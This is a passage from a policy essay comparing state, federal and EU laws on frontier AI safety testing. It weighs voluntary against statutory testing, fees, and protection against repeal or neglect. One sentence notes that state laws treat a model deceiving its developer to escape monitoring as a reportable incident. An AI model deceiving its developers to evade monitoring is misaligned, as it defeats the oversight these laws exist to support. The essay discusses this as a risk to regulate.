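California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, followed SB 1047, a tougher bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. While legislators were still debating SB 53 and similar bills, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that the bills left out SB 1047's most controversial parts, such as liability for developers. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to tell the state about serious safety incidents. They may not punish employees who raise concerns. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must also publish a report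 that explains how far outside evaluators were involved, but a company that used none can comply by saying so.

New York's RAISE Act was stronger when the legislature passed it in June 2025, and would have barred companies from releasing models that posed certain risks. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it much closer to California's law. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois has also passed a frontier safety bill, which FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* mentions in its comparison of state and federal proposals.

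Definitions matter in laws that depend on disclosure. FPF points out that the Great American AI Act would have counted some dangerous incidents in which nobody was hurt, whereas the state laws generally require actual harm. But the state laws count cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, which the federal draft left out. Testers would want reports of both kinds of incident.

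The European Union's AI Act goes further. It presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, poses "systemic risk." Developers of such models must test them (including by attacking them), reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The code of practice that most leading developers signed as a way of complying also calls for independent evaluators, though the act itself does not require them. The code allows exceptions, such as when a developer cannot find a qualified evaluator.

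Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines. It can also demand access to a model to evaluate it, and can order a developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. No American state has comparable powers. But the Commission does not approve models in advance, and its evaluations are meant for investigating a suspected problem. The European law therefore gives regulators more power to act on a dangerous model than CAISI's agreements do, but is less likely to help them find the danger before release.

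### The case for staying voluntary

Many people in the industry and the Trump administration would rather keep testing voluntary, and one of their good arguments is that voluntary arrangements are quick. The White House's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026, three months after the companies signed the accord at the White House, to hire outside safety auditors. Most of SAFE's measures would not take effect until 18 months after passage. A statute could narrow the gap by requiring companies to provide access to their models from the first day, since CAISI already knows how to test them, and leaving the harder rules for later.

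Companies may also be more open with a tester who cannot punish them. If every finding could lead to a fine, lawyers would probably attend meetings like the ones OpenAI held with UK AISI in 2025. In American aviation, pilots can report mistakes to NASA, which removes their names. The aviation regulator generally does not use the reports to punish them. An AI law could likewise separate testers from the officials who impose penalties, and protect a developer that promptly reports a flaw and fixes it. The protection should not cover a developer that hides a flaw.

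Tests also go out of date. If Congress had written CVE-Bench into a statute in 2025, the test would have been outdated a year later. Thresholds based on training operations go out of date too, because developers keep finding ways to get more ability out of less computation. The statute should therefore name the dangers, require developers to give testers access, and let the testers choose the tests and adjust the threshold every year. That gives officials more discretion, so Congress should set limits on it clear enough to satisfy the Supreme Court.

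The most serious argument is about political abuse. A president who can lawfully block a model has leverage over the company that makes it, whereas a company can refuse voluntary testing. This argument was stronger before the export control on Anthropic, which showed that the government could stop a model even though CAISI's agreements were voluntary.

A statute could reduce the danger by limiting reviews to named risks, such as cyberattacks and weapons, and by forbidding officials to ask for changes to a model's answers about politics. Officials who block a release should have to give written reasons, which a judge could examine within days, in secret if necessary. Congress could also require a public list of the models reviewed and the companies allowed early access. These rules would not stop a determined president, but they would at least create a record of any abuse.

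### Repeal, starvation and neglect

Supporters of voluntary testing can fairly point out that Congress can repeal a statute, but repeal is much harder than revoking an order, since both chambers have to agree and a minority in the Senate can usually block a bill. A federal law that leaves state laws in place also limits the damage from a repeal, because California's rules would survive. The drafts that would have overridden state law would have left the country depending on a single federal law, with very little else in place if Congress later weakened it.

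Cutting the testers' budget is easier than repealing the law and attracts less attention. Charging developers fees would help protect testing from such cuts. Drug companies' fees already provide a large part of the Food and Drug Administration's budget, and frontier developers could easily afford to fund CAISI many times over. The law should set the fees, because if they were negotiated, the testers might come to depend on the companies' goodwill again.

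Whether testing lasts also depends on what happens when testers run out of time. If the model can then go on sale, an underfunded agency approves everything by default, and companies that dislike testing have a reason to lobby for cuts to its budget. Making the model wait would give those companies a reason to lobby for more testers, but a staff shortage or an official with a grudge could then delay a harmless model for months. A reasonable compromise would let the model go on sale after 30 days unless the agency asks a judge for a fixed extension, and would set the developer's fee high enough for the agency to hire the staff it needs to finish on time.

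Neglect is the hardest failure to prevent. Congress voted in 2024 to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. Trump then told the Justice Department not to enforce it and repeatedly extended that instruction, while the app stayed online. A president could treat a testing law the same way. Courts can sometimes order an agency to meet a clear statutory deadline, so "shall test within 30 days" would be harder to ignore than "may test." Letting people outside the federal government enforce the law would be safer still. State attorneys general could sue a developer that releases a model without submitting it, and SAFE's liability rules would let a victim sue even if CAISI had stopped doing its work.
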